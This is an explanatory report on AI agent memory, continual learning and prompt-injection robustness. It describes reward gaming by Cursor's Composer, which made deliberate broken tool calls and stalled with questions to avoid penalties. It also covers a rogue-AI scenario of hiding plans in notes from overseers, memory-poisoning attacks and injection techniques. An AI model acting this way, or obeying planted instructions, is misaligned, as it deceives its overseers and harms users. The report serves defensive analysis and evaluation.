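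Keeping lessons from different kinds of work apart can reduce the conflict. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code in several recurring families of tasks. An agent could save an instruction only after tests showed that it worked. When agents retrieved instructions only for the family they were working on, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

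In a further 27 trials, this separated memory beat a shared one by 0.063 and a never-updated one by 0.055, so sharing was slightly worse than never updating. Even a true, well-tested lesson can do harm when the agent applies it to the wrong job. Separating the lessons works when the families are easy to tell apart, but many jobs aren't labeled.

### What text memory still does badly

Choosing what to keep is difficult because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. A system that keeps too little can lose the record of an allergy you mentioned only once. RecMem's rule of waiting for a subject to recur would create this risk if it applied to everything, so RecMem also keeps the original exchanges searchable. Keeping too much makes useful entries hard to find among irrelevant ones, a problem that *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes in memory stores that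 grow without management.

Agents also struggle to use many connected facts at once. Suppose you ask whether you can have dinner with a friend on Friday. The answer might depend on a flight you booked in March, a delay you mentioned yesterday and your friend's move to another city. None of those facts closely resembles the question, so a similarity search could miss all three.

Agents may fail to combine relevant experience even when it is available to them. In one Continual Learning Bench task, agents estimate how long patients survive, using a series of clinical studies that define and record their variables differently. Experts confirmed that an agent could learn the underlying pattern, but every system scored close to zero, apparently because coincidental correlations in individual studies misled it.

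The third problem is turning experience into a skill. A person who has fixed 20 similar faults usually has a general method and some sense of when it applies. Many memory systems are meant to produce something similar by having a model rewrite its notes after each task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the rewriting itself damages the notes.

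One experiment used 19 visual reasoning puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes. The model then saw the correct solutions one after another and updated its notes after each one. Its accuracy fell to about 54%. When it instead wrote its notes in a single pass over all the solutions, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

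Stronger models that managed their own memory showed a milder version of the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80% and then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started. Zhang and colleagues give three causes. Models group together experiences that only look alike, they leave out the conditions under which a lesson holds, and they draw rules that are too specific when all their experience is of one kind. Keeping the original records worked about as well as most methods for extracting lessons from them.

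These failures don't look like a permanent barrier. Cheng and colleagues avoided some of them with simple precautions. *ContinualSkillBench*, a test with 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, found that working through tasks in sequence generally helps, though how much varies widely between models. But keeping the original records is only a temporary solution, because they grow without limit. Eventually an agent has to compress them, which current models do badly.

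### Who can read the notes, and who can change them

For the secret coordination in Karnofsky's scenario, a rogue AI would mostly need recall, the part of memory that has improved fastest. It could use a list of recruits and account numbers without generalising from experience, and if it deliberately wrote the list to a file, it wouldn't depend on a background process to identify the list as important. Poor note-taking is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to long-term coordination.

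The better obstacle is that people can read the notes. Han and colleagues find that memory outside the model best supports tracing where a record came from, controlling access to it and proving its deletion, while memory in the weights supports these least. Customers value some of the same properties. ChatGPT's users can open a summary of what it has stored about them and correct it, and a company that handles personal data needs to be able to delete it. So for now, the memory that companies sell is also the kind that is easiest to inspect.

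That helps only if someone checks the memories. A service with hundreds of millions of users has far too many for people to read, so automated systems would have to do most of the checking. An agent trying to hide its plans could also disguise them as ordinary work notes.

Anyone who can write to an agent's memory can change what the agent does later. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false fact or an instruction there. Ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the session, but a poisoned entry can affect the agent weeks later. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's saved memories that made the Mac app send the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server. OpenAI later blocked that route.

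An attacker needs to control only a small part of the memory store. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues altered less than 0.1% of the records that several agents relied on, and their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. They chose trigger words that made the agents retrieve the poisoned records, and the agents behaved almost normally when those words were absent. Automatic memory may make such attacks harder to notice, because a background process can save planted text without the user asking.

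Poisoning could also help people trying to stop a rogue AI. If they gained access to its notes, they could delete the record of its plans or replace a real account number with a false one. A new session that had only those notes would be unlikely to detect the change. To protect itself, the AI would need backups or cryptographic signatures on its records. Both are standard products, and companies that want to protect their customers' agents from poisoning have good reason to add them.

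## Can agents keep learning after they are deployed?

Notes change what a model reads, but every session still starts with the weights the company released. Some researchers also want to update the weights using an agent's work, so that experience affects how the model responds and not just what it can look up. Both methods count as continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Updating the weights is harder, mainly because new training tends to destroy old abilities.

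### Why a day's work can damage a model

Suppose a company trains its agent every night on that day's work, and today the agent did nothing but process invoices. The training software measures the model's error on examples from the day and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the error on today's examples)

The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Only invoices count towards the error. But the model uses the same weights to write French and do algebra, so a step that makes it better at invoices can ruin its French without adding to the error. After enough steps, the model may be good at invoices and bad at much else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since 1989.

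A model's original training mostly avoids the problem by mixing subjects, so that each step has to suit French and algebra as well. A company could do the same every night by mixing old examples with the new ones, which engineers call replay. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to replay grows as a model learns more, and that today's models have been through several rounds of training, all of which would need replaying.

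Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley also measured how much old knowledge a model can lose when it learns new facts. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one at a time, using many rewordings of each. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89%. The training had overwritten old knowledge even though a thousand facts are far too few to fill a network of that size.

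### Changing fewer numbers

One way to limit the damage is to leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them, called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, engineers take a matrix W and add the product of two much thinner ones:

W' = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training sets only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 new numbers, less than 1% as many as W contains. An adapter takes little compute to train and little space to store, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

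The model can still forget while the adapter is in place, because BA can change the output on every subject. In the trivia experiment, LoRA reduced the drop only from 89% to 71%. A 2024 study by Dan Biderman and others, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that models trained with LoRA forget less than fully retrained ones but also learn less.

Lin and colleagues got much better results by choosing which numbers to change. They replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a few for each word. Some slots help with everything, including grammar, so changing them is dangerous. The researchers therefore scored each slot by how specific it was to the new material:

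score = (share of the new material's reads that go to this slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (here 1,000), and n is the number of those batches in which the model read the slot. A slot the model reads in every batch scores zero, because log 1 = 0. Training only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step taught the model at least as many facts as the other methods did, and the model's NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%.

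This method needed a model built with memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to models that are already trained. The models again forgot little, whereas full retraining badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly test whether a model can take in new facts. Learning to do a job better could require changes in many more places, which would make it harder to avoid the slots that the model's other abilities depend on.

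### Fast layers, slow layers and sleep

An ordinary language model has only two kinds of memory, a context window that changes with every word and weights that stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (2025), from Google researchers, introduces a design called Hope, which has a chain of layers that update at different rates in between. One layer might change every few hundred words and another only rarely. New information enters the fast layers first and can pass to slower ones, where later material is less likely to overwrite it.

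The same paper treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size has to discard old information to make room for new. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Both could be right, since a network that keeps learning must eventually lose some details, as people do, but it needn't lose most of its general knowledge after learning a thousand trivia facts.

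The Google group then added a phase in which the model stops taking in new material and reorganises what it has. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) splits this phase in two. In the first part, the software unlocks unused weights in a slower layer, trains only those weights to reproduce what the model can do with its fast memory, and then clears space in the faster layer. In the second part, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. The software trains separate copies of the model on different samples of this material and rewards the model for the samples that improved a copy's test results.

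Behrouz and colleagues tested the first part by having models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in their original training. A model that relied on its context window could learn either language alone, but its performance dropped sharply when it had to learn one after the other. The version of Hope with three stages of consolidation learned them in sequence almost as well as it learned each separately.

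In one test, dreaming helped a model learn new facts. Before any training, the model correctly answered 31.9% of questions about 200 passages without seeing the text. It answered 32.0% after ordinary training on the passages, 36.2% after the sleep phase without dreaming, and 46.2% after the sleep phase with dreaming. So models learn more from practice questions and restatements than from the raw text. But 46.2% is still a poor score, since the model could probably have answered most of the questions by rereading the passages.

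### Memory in an adapter

An agent can also update an adapter in the middle of a job. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this, called TMEM, in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*. Whenever the model's context reaches a set length, the model writes question-and-answer pairs about its work. The software then trains an adapter on these pairs, clears the context, and lets the agent continue without written notes.

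The table compares TMEM with other kinds of memory on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. All four methods used the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

| Memory | Exact answers | Time per question | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.7 seconds | 78.5 GB |
| Retrieved notes | 17.8% | 15.3 seconds | 13.2 GB |
| Running summary | 23.2% | 5.1 seconds | 12.7 GB |
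| Adapter (TMEM) | 25.5% | 6.6 seconds | 22.9 GB |

The adapter won by a small margin, and by a larger one with an 8-billion-weight model. When Ren and colleagues trained the adapter on the raw conversation instead of on questions and answers, its score fell from 25.5% to 7.6%, which fits Google's finding about practice material. They also tried tasks that require applying unfamiliar rules and procedures, keeping only those that a somewhat stronger model could at least partly solve. On these tasks, the larger model scored 33.9% with the adapter and 32.2% with no memory. TMEM seems to be a decent way to store facts, but there is little evidence yet that it teaches skills.

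An adapter normally fits only the model it was trained for, so a company that upgrades its model would have to throw away what the agent has learned. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, get around this by keeping the memory separate from the model. One network condenses each session into a fixed-size block of numbers, q, and a learned gate combines it with the existing memory, h:

new h = z × old h + (1 − z) × q

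The gate sets a value z between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. When z is 0.9, the gate keeps nine tenths of the old value. A decoder then converts the memory into an adapter for whichever model is in use. When the company changes models, only the decoder needs retraining.

On PERMA, a test of remembering a user's preferences across many sessions, a model scored 85.5% with RPMem and 72.5% with the whole history in its context window. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhao and colleagues had trained the gate on other users from the same test. They also replaced a 4-billion-weight model with an 8-billion-weight one halfway through some histories and transferred the memory. The larger model then scored 85.4% on one part of the test, compared with 91.2% when it had been used from the start. RPMem also reduced the model's general ability, lowering its score for following instructions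 from 81.7% to 77.9%.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these methods, training software calculates the new weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which the model chose them itself. The model was Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. It had access to those weights and to its graded answers to practice maths problems, and it could run itself up to 20 times. The experiment's software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to write code that changed its weights and then test whether the change had helped.

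The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Many of the original failures occurred because the model repeated itself until it ran out of space, which had little to do with mathematics. On one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edit added 0.5 to a single setting in every layer of one type, after which the model finished more of its answers. This reduced the repetition, but there is no evidence that the model learned any new mathematics.

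In a second task, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy could no longer solve anything. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values. This raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged copy.

The three smaller models couldn't do this. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion one broke itself and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Even the largest model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions in the main series. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains don't yet build on one another. Larger models might do better, but Fan and colleagues tested only these four sizes.

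The experiment matters for a stolen copy because it needed little equipment. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and TMEM also runs on a single GPU when used with a small model. A rogue AI that had lost its developer's engineers and note-keeping servers could still try to learn in these ways, and people would find what it learned much harder to read than a file of notes.

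### What companies already do

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, uses its customers' work to update the weights of a commercial agent, its own coding model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

1. Cursor gathers billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from people's sessions with the current version.
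2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards, for instance according to whether they keep the code or complain about it.
3. Cursor updates the model's weights and checks the new version on standard tests, in case it has become worse at something.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day doesn't need a large gain from each cycle.

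Learning from users also taught Composer to avoid penalties in ways Cursor hadn't intended. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the penalty. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A company that updated its model automatically with less monitoring might have released these behaviours to all its users.

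Cursor's users all contribute to one shared model, Composer, so it improves at programming in general but doesn't learn any one firm's ways of working. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Engram, a start-up, already sells models whose weights absorb a team's knowledge. Its founders are Biderman, of the LoRA study, and Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory. *Memory and Continual Learning*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, quotes Engram's claim that its models are "always training". There is little independent evidence of how well such products work.

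The largest AI companies have good reasons to be more cautious. Their models do thousands of different jobs, so an update that helps programmers could make the model worse for translators or doctors, and the companies would have to test every new version on all of this work. Training one shared model on everybody's conversations also creates a privacy problem, because the model may repeat one customer's secrets to another, and removing a fact from the model's weights is much harder than deleting a note.

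Separate weights for each customer would prevent that kind of leak but cost more to run. A server normally handles many people's requests together and reads each weight from memory once for the whole group, which it can't do if everyone has a different model. Adapters are much cheaper because customers can share the original weights. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes, while RPMem stores about 38 megabytes for one user, roughly 400 times less. Cost therefore looks like the easiest of these problems to solve.

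As of early December 2026, none of the largest companies appears to have released a general assistant that updates its weights from each customer's work, though unreleased systems may have got further. *The sleep framework*, Google Research's 27 October announcement of the method, still describes deployed language models as largely static. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, as quoted in *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

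### Are good notes enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that continual learning will be easier than it looks, and it may not require new weights. A model can already program, write and use a spreadsheet when it starts a job. Much of what it lacks is local information, such as which client hates phone calls or how the company tests its software, and that fits easily into notes. Adding a note doesn't damage the model's existing skills, and the next model can read the same file as it is.

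Models are also getting better at using what they read. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay that defends this approach, gives the example of an irrelevant note about apples at the start of a conversation. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, always mentioned the note, whereas Claude ignored it. If this improvement continues and models also make better use of long contexts, notes could become a useful substitute for learning on the job during 2026 and 2027.

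The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks notes will never be enough for a whole job. His essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares today's agents to a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first student tries to play, writes down what she has learned and leaves. The next reads her notes and tries, and so on. The notes get longer, but nobody practises long enough to become a saxophonist. A good employee also improves through hundreds of small corrections, many of which they couldn't put into words.

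Patel (2025) also sees evidence for his view in how AI companies spend their money. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* observes that they pay suppliers to build training exercises in skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If models could learn as people do, they would pick up such skills at work. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that the companies meanwhile throw away their most valuable data, the record of what happened when their models did real work.

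The saxophone comparison slightly understates what language models can do. A model doesn't start each session as a complete novice, and an agent can leave behind working programs as well as advice, which no saxophonist can do. But Patel is probably right about skills that depend on judgement. Agents learned only modestly from experience in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, and repeated rewriting often made notes worse. The Manchu and Kalamang result also suggests that models learn poorly within a context window when they have to learn one difficult thing after another.

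The experiments on changing weights don't settle the dispute either. Most of them used small models, which are worse than the best ones at using notes, and tested facts or preferences more than skills. Cursor has shown that training on real work can improve a skill, but its training uses far more experience than any single employer could provide.

A better test would give two copies of one leading model the same long job, such as maintaining a large program for six months, and the same total computing budget. Both would keep the best notes possible, but only one would also update its weights. Researchers would then give both copies new tasks from the same job, along with unrelated tests to check for forgetting. If the copy with only notes kept improving for as long as a good new employee does, and the weight updates added little, Patel would be wrong. If it stopped improving after a few weeks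 while the other copy kept improving, companies would have a strong reason to accept the cost and risk of changing weights.

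## How hard is it now to hijack an agent?

Whether an agent learns by keeping notes or by updating its weights, a stranger may still be able to take it over by getting it to read the right words. This attack, called prompt injection, has become much harder since early 2025, at least against the best-defended models. How much harder depends on who is attacking, how many tries they get and what software surrounds the model. For example, one Claude model failed about 2% of the time in one browser test and 80% of the time in another.

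### Instructions and data in one stream

The developer's rules, the user's request and the tools' output all reach the model in one prompt, with markers showing where each part begins. In training, the model learns to give the most weight to the developer's rules and the least to material from tools. But this is only a learned tendency, without the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database.

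*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which you ask an agent whether you have any urgent email. An advertisement in your inbox contains an attacker's instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model obeys, it uses the mail tool to mark the email as read, then summarizes everything else. You miss the deadline and have no reason to suspect the advertisement.

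Developers can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because useful work often involves following such instructions. For example, an agent may need to follow the installation steps in a project's README or send figures that a colleague requested by email. The model has to judge which requests the user would want it to carry out. Attackers make this harder by imitating sources the model trusts. Some write text that looks like new rules from the developer, while others imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model seems to have already considered and approved the harmful action.

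The email attack is an indirect injection, in which a third party plants text in material the agent reads. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for people who use agents, because the victim has done nothing wrong and may never find out.

### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran what was then the largest public contest in attacking agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 leading models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and a policy to follow. In one, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14, and the attacker had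 to get it to buy a gun.

More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in all the scenarios. The success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. Zou and colleagues calculated these rates per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts, which would explain why only about 3.4% of all attempts in the contest succeeded.

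They then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. With one query per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models broke them in close to 100%.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed considerably in robustness although they had similar abilities. Letting a model reason for longer didn't consistently help either. These results suggest that companies have to work on robustness separately from general ability.

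Gray Swan's next contest covered only indirect injection, and Dziemian and colleagues published its results in March 2026. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attackers usually had to cause the harm and keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. But unlike real criminals, they could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted message, and they don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

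About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate in the 2025 contest was similar, at 3.4%, but the scenarios, rules and models had all changed, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents had improved. Ability was again a poor guide to robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

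They also reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against the weakly defended Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A successful attack on a robust model is therefore rare but valuable, because it will probably work on most competing models too. One group of nearly identical attacks, based on telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

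### How to read a success rate

AI companies publish similar measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In early 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in several kinds of work. Where the attacker had more than one try, the table gives the share of tasks in which at least one try succeeded.

| Kind of work | Tries | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
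| Writing code | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Using a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Using a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The model used extended reasoning in the graphical tests and standard reasoning in the browser test. In the coding tests, it resisted every attack in both modes. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on at least 70% of the coding tasks within 200 tries.

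The number of tries matters a great deal. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. At 17.8%, the rate for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the chance should be 86% after ten tries and nearly 100% after 200. But Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200 tries, even though the attacker was learning from its failures, which should have made it more successful than this calculation implies.

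This is because tries at the same task aren't independent, and some tasks resist repeated attack. All the percentages for 200 tries in the graphical test are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 tasks, with attacks succeeding on 11 within 200 tries and failing on three. If every try at those three failed, and 22.7% of tries at each of the others succeeded, the averages would be 17.8% for one try and 78.6% for 200, as Anthropic reported. Real tasks surely vary more than that. Still, estimating the success rate for many tries from the rate for one is risky, and an attacker who can choose the task will choose one where attacks are likely to succeed.

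With so few tasks, each one changes the result by seven percentage points. The safeguards apparently protected only three more tasks from a persistent attacker.

Test results also depend on whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, researchers replay a list of known attacks. This is easy to run and makes models easy to compare, but a model can learn to resist the attacks on the list and still be vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the model responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break through defences against prompt injection. According to Dziemian and colleagues, earlier tests of some defences that fell to such attacks had reported attack success rates of 0%.

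Adaptive attackers also differ in strength. Claude Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on Anthropic's earlier graphical test when it used extended reasoning, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker. That attacker succeeded on 28.0% of single tries against the same model, and on 78.6% of tasks within 200 tries. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on a subsequent Claude model, reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 2% to 3% of scenarios in the original browser test, but in 80.41% in a later one without safeguards. The model hadn't become weaker, so a low score may mean only that nobody has yet built a good enough attacker.

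Results also depend on whether the testers attacked the model alone or the whole product. Anthropic's safeguards consist mainly of classifiers, programs that look for injections in what the agent reads and alert the model. For browsing, Anthropic replaced a set of safeguards that let attacks through in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with a set that let them through in three (0.77%), because the new set raised false alarms one fifteenth as often in real use. Anthropic therefore gave up very little security for a product that interrupts its users much less. The figures for the model alone are more relevant to a stolen copy, which would run without these classifiers.

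### Claude since Opus 4.6

Later Claude models did much better against the stronger attackers. On the graphical test, a single attack attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 17.8% against Opus 4.6. On the browser test that Opus 4.6 had failed badly, Mythos Preview without safeguards was hijacked in one of 148 scenarios.

The next models did not improve on every test. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic placed it between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its own coding and computer-use tests. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on Mythos 5's coding succeeded 0.41% of the time with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

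The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from the model's system card, that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the model is immune, because a model that fails in 2.3% of such scenarios would still get through 129 of them without a failure about one time in 20. A stronger attacker might also get a different result, as with Opus 4.5.

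These figures don't cover Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, had improved further against indirect injection, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

### GPT-Red, a model trained to attack

Human testers find useful attacks, but too slowly to supply the huge number of examples that training needs. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes a language model that the company built to do this work. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing with each other:

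1. The training software sets up a scenario and specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a file.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, sees how a defending model responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a genuine failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
4. The software updates both sides. As the defenders learn to resist familiar attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones to keep earning rewards.

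The defender's reward has to depend partly on completing the original task, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to hijack but useless. OpenAI says its tests showed no loss of ordinary ability and no tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

GPT-Red became much better than people at breaking older models. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from the contest by Dziemian and colleagues and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1, which hadn't been trained to resist it. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. If OpenAI took the human results from the original contest, the comparison somewhat overstates GPT-Red's advantage, because GPT-5.1 joined that contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model. But the gap is too large for the smaller number of attempts to explain all of it.

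OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy first. It got Vendy to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new product worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The stakes were low, but Vendy handled real stock and real customers, and the attack that worked in the simulation also worked on the real agent.

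After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a method known as adversarial training. It had used weaker versions of GPT-Red on each new model since GPT-5.3. One of these versions discovered a type of attack based on imitation reasoning that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also shows steady progress on older tests, with the score for resisting attacks on web search and function calls rising from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 70% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Sol.

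GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which users attack their own assistant, succeeded against Sol only 0.05% of the time. Its indirect attacks, which reached the model through tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads a stranger's email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94% for the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, so Sol, the largest model, was slightly easier to hijack this way than the other two.

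GPT-Red is good evidence that commercial pressure is helping to reduce this weakness. OpenAI used as much computing power to train it as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage in which a company teaches a finished language model how to behave. Two years of demand did little to improve agents' general reliability, but their resistance to hijacking improved within months once OpenAI had an attacker that could produce enough training examples. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself because criminals could use it, but this doesn't stop others from training a similar attacker.

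### OpenAI's later results

Sol had trained against GPT-Red, so a test with GPT-Red as the attacker could make it look more robust than it is. Gray Swan's benchmark is a useful check because its attacks came from people in public contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Sol with its successor on 1,810 of these attacks. The estimated rate of success within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra.

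The 27.0% rate is not a sign that Sol did unusually badly against unfamiliar attacks. The rate in OpenAI's own test was only 3.77%, but that was for one try, and 15 independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 44% of the time.

OpenAI's own test may overstate how well Astra resists attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in that test, a failure rate of 0.21%, about 18 times lower than Sol's. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Astra's rate was still about a third of Sol's. From OpenAI's result, the formula would predict that attackers succeed within 15 tries 3% of the time, but on the benchmark they succeeded 8.5% of the time. The tests use different scenarios, so some difference is expected, but the pattern would also fit if Astra had learned to resist the attacker it trained against better than it resists attackers in general. Against direct attacks, Astra's score was 99.99%.

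Gray Swan's benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks from contests held before Astra existed, so people who could study Astra and adapt their attacks to it would probably succeed more often. That is one reason not to give much weight to the difference between Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% reported for Claude Opus 5. Another is that the two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark or different safeguards.

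OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures above are for the September model only.

Even a 0.21% success rate matters when agents are so widely used. If 100,000 agents read a web page containing such an attack, it will hijack about 210 of them. The harm depends on what those agents can do. An agent that can only summarise pages might give a misleading answer, while one with access to a bank account could lose its user's money. Some experts doubt that training can ever bring the rate to zero, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be fully solved within the model, according to the security blog Superalign.

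The tests are becoming more realistic. Gray Swan now repeats its indirect-injection contest every few months with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week Gray Swan contest with large prizes for attacks on the harnesses that companies use in their products. Attackers in that contest have to get past the surrounding software as well as the model, so it is a better guide to the risk for customers than a test of the model alone.

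## Can an agent ever be made fully robust?

The best-defended models now resist almost every hidden instruction in some tests. Further training might remove the remaining failures, or it might reach a point where no amount of training can reduce the failure rate further. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will resist every attack, and there are reasons to doubt that anybody ever will. But engineers can already make some attacks impossible by building software around the model, although the agent then completes fewer tasks.

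### What the theorems prove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a mathematical argument for a floor. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

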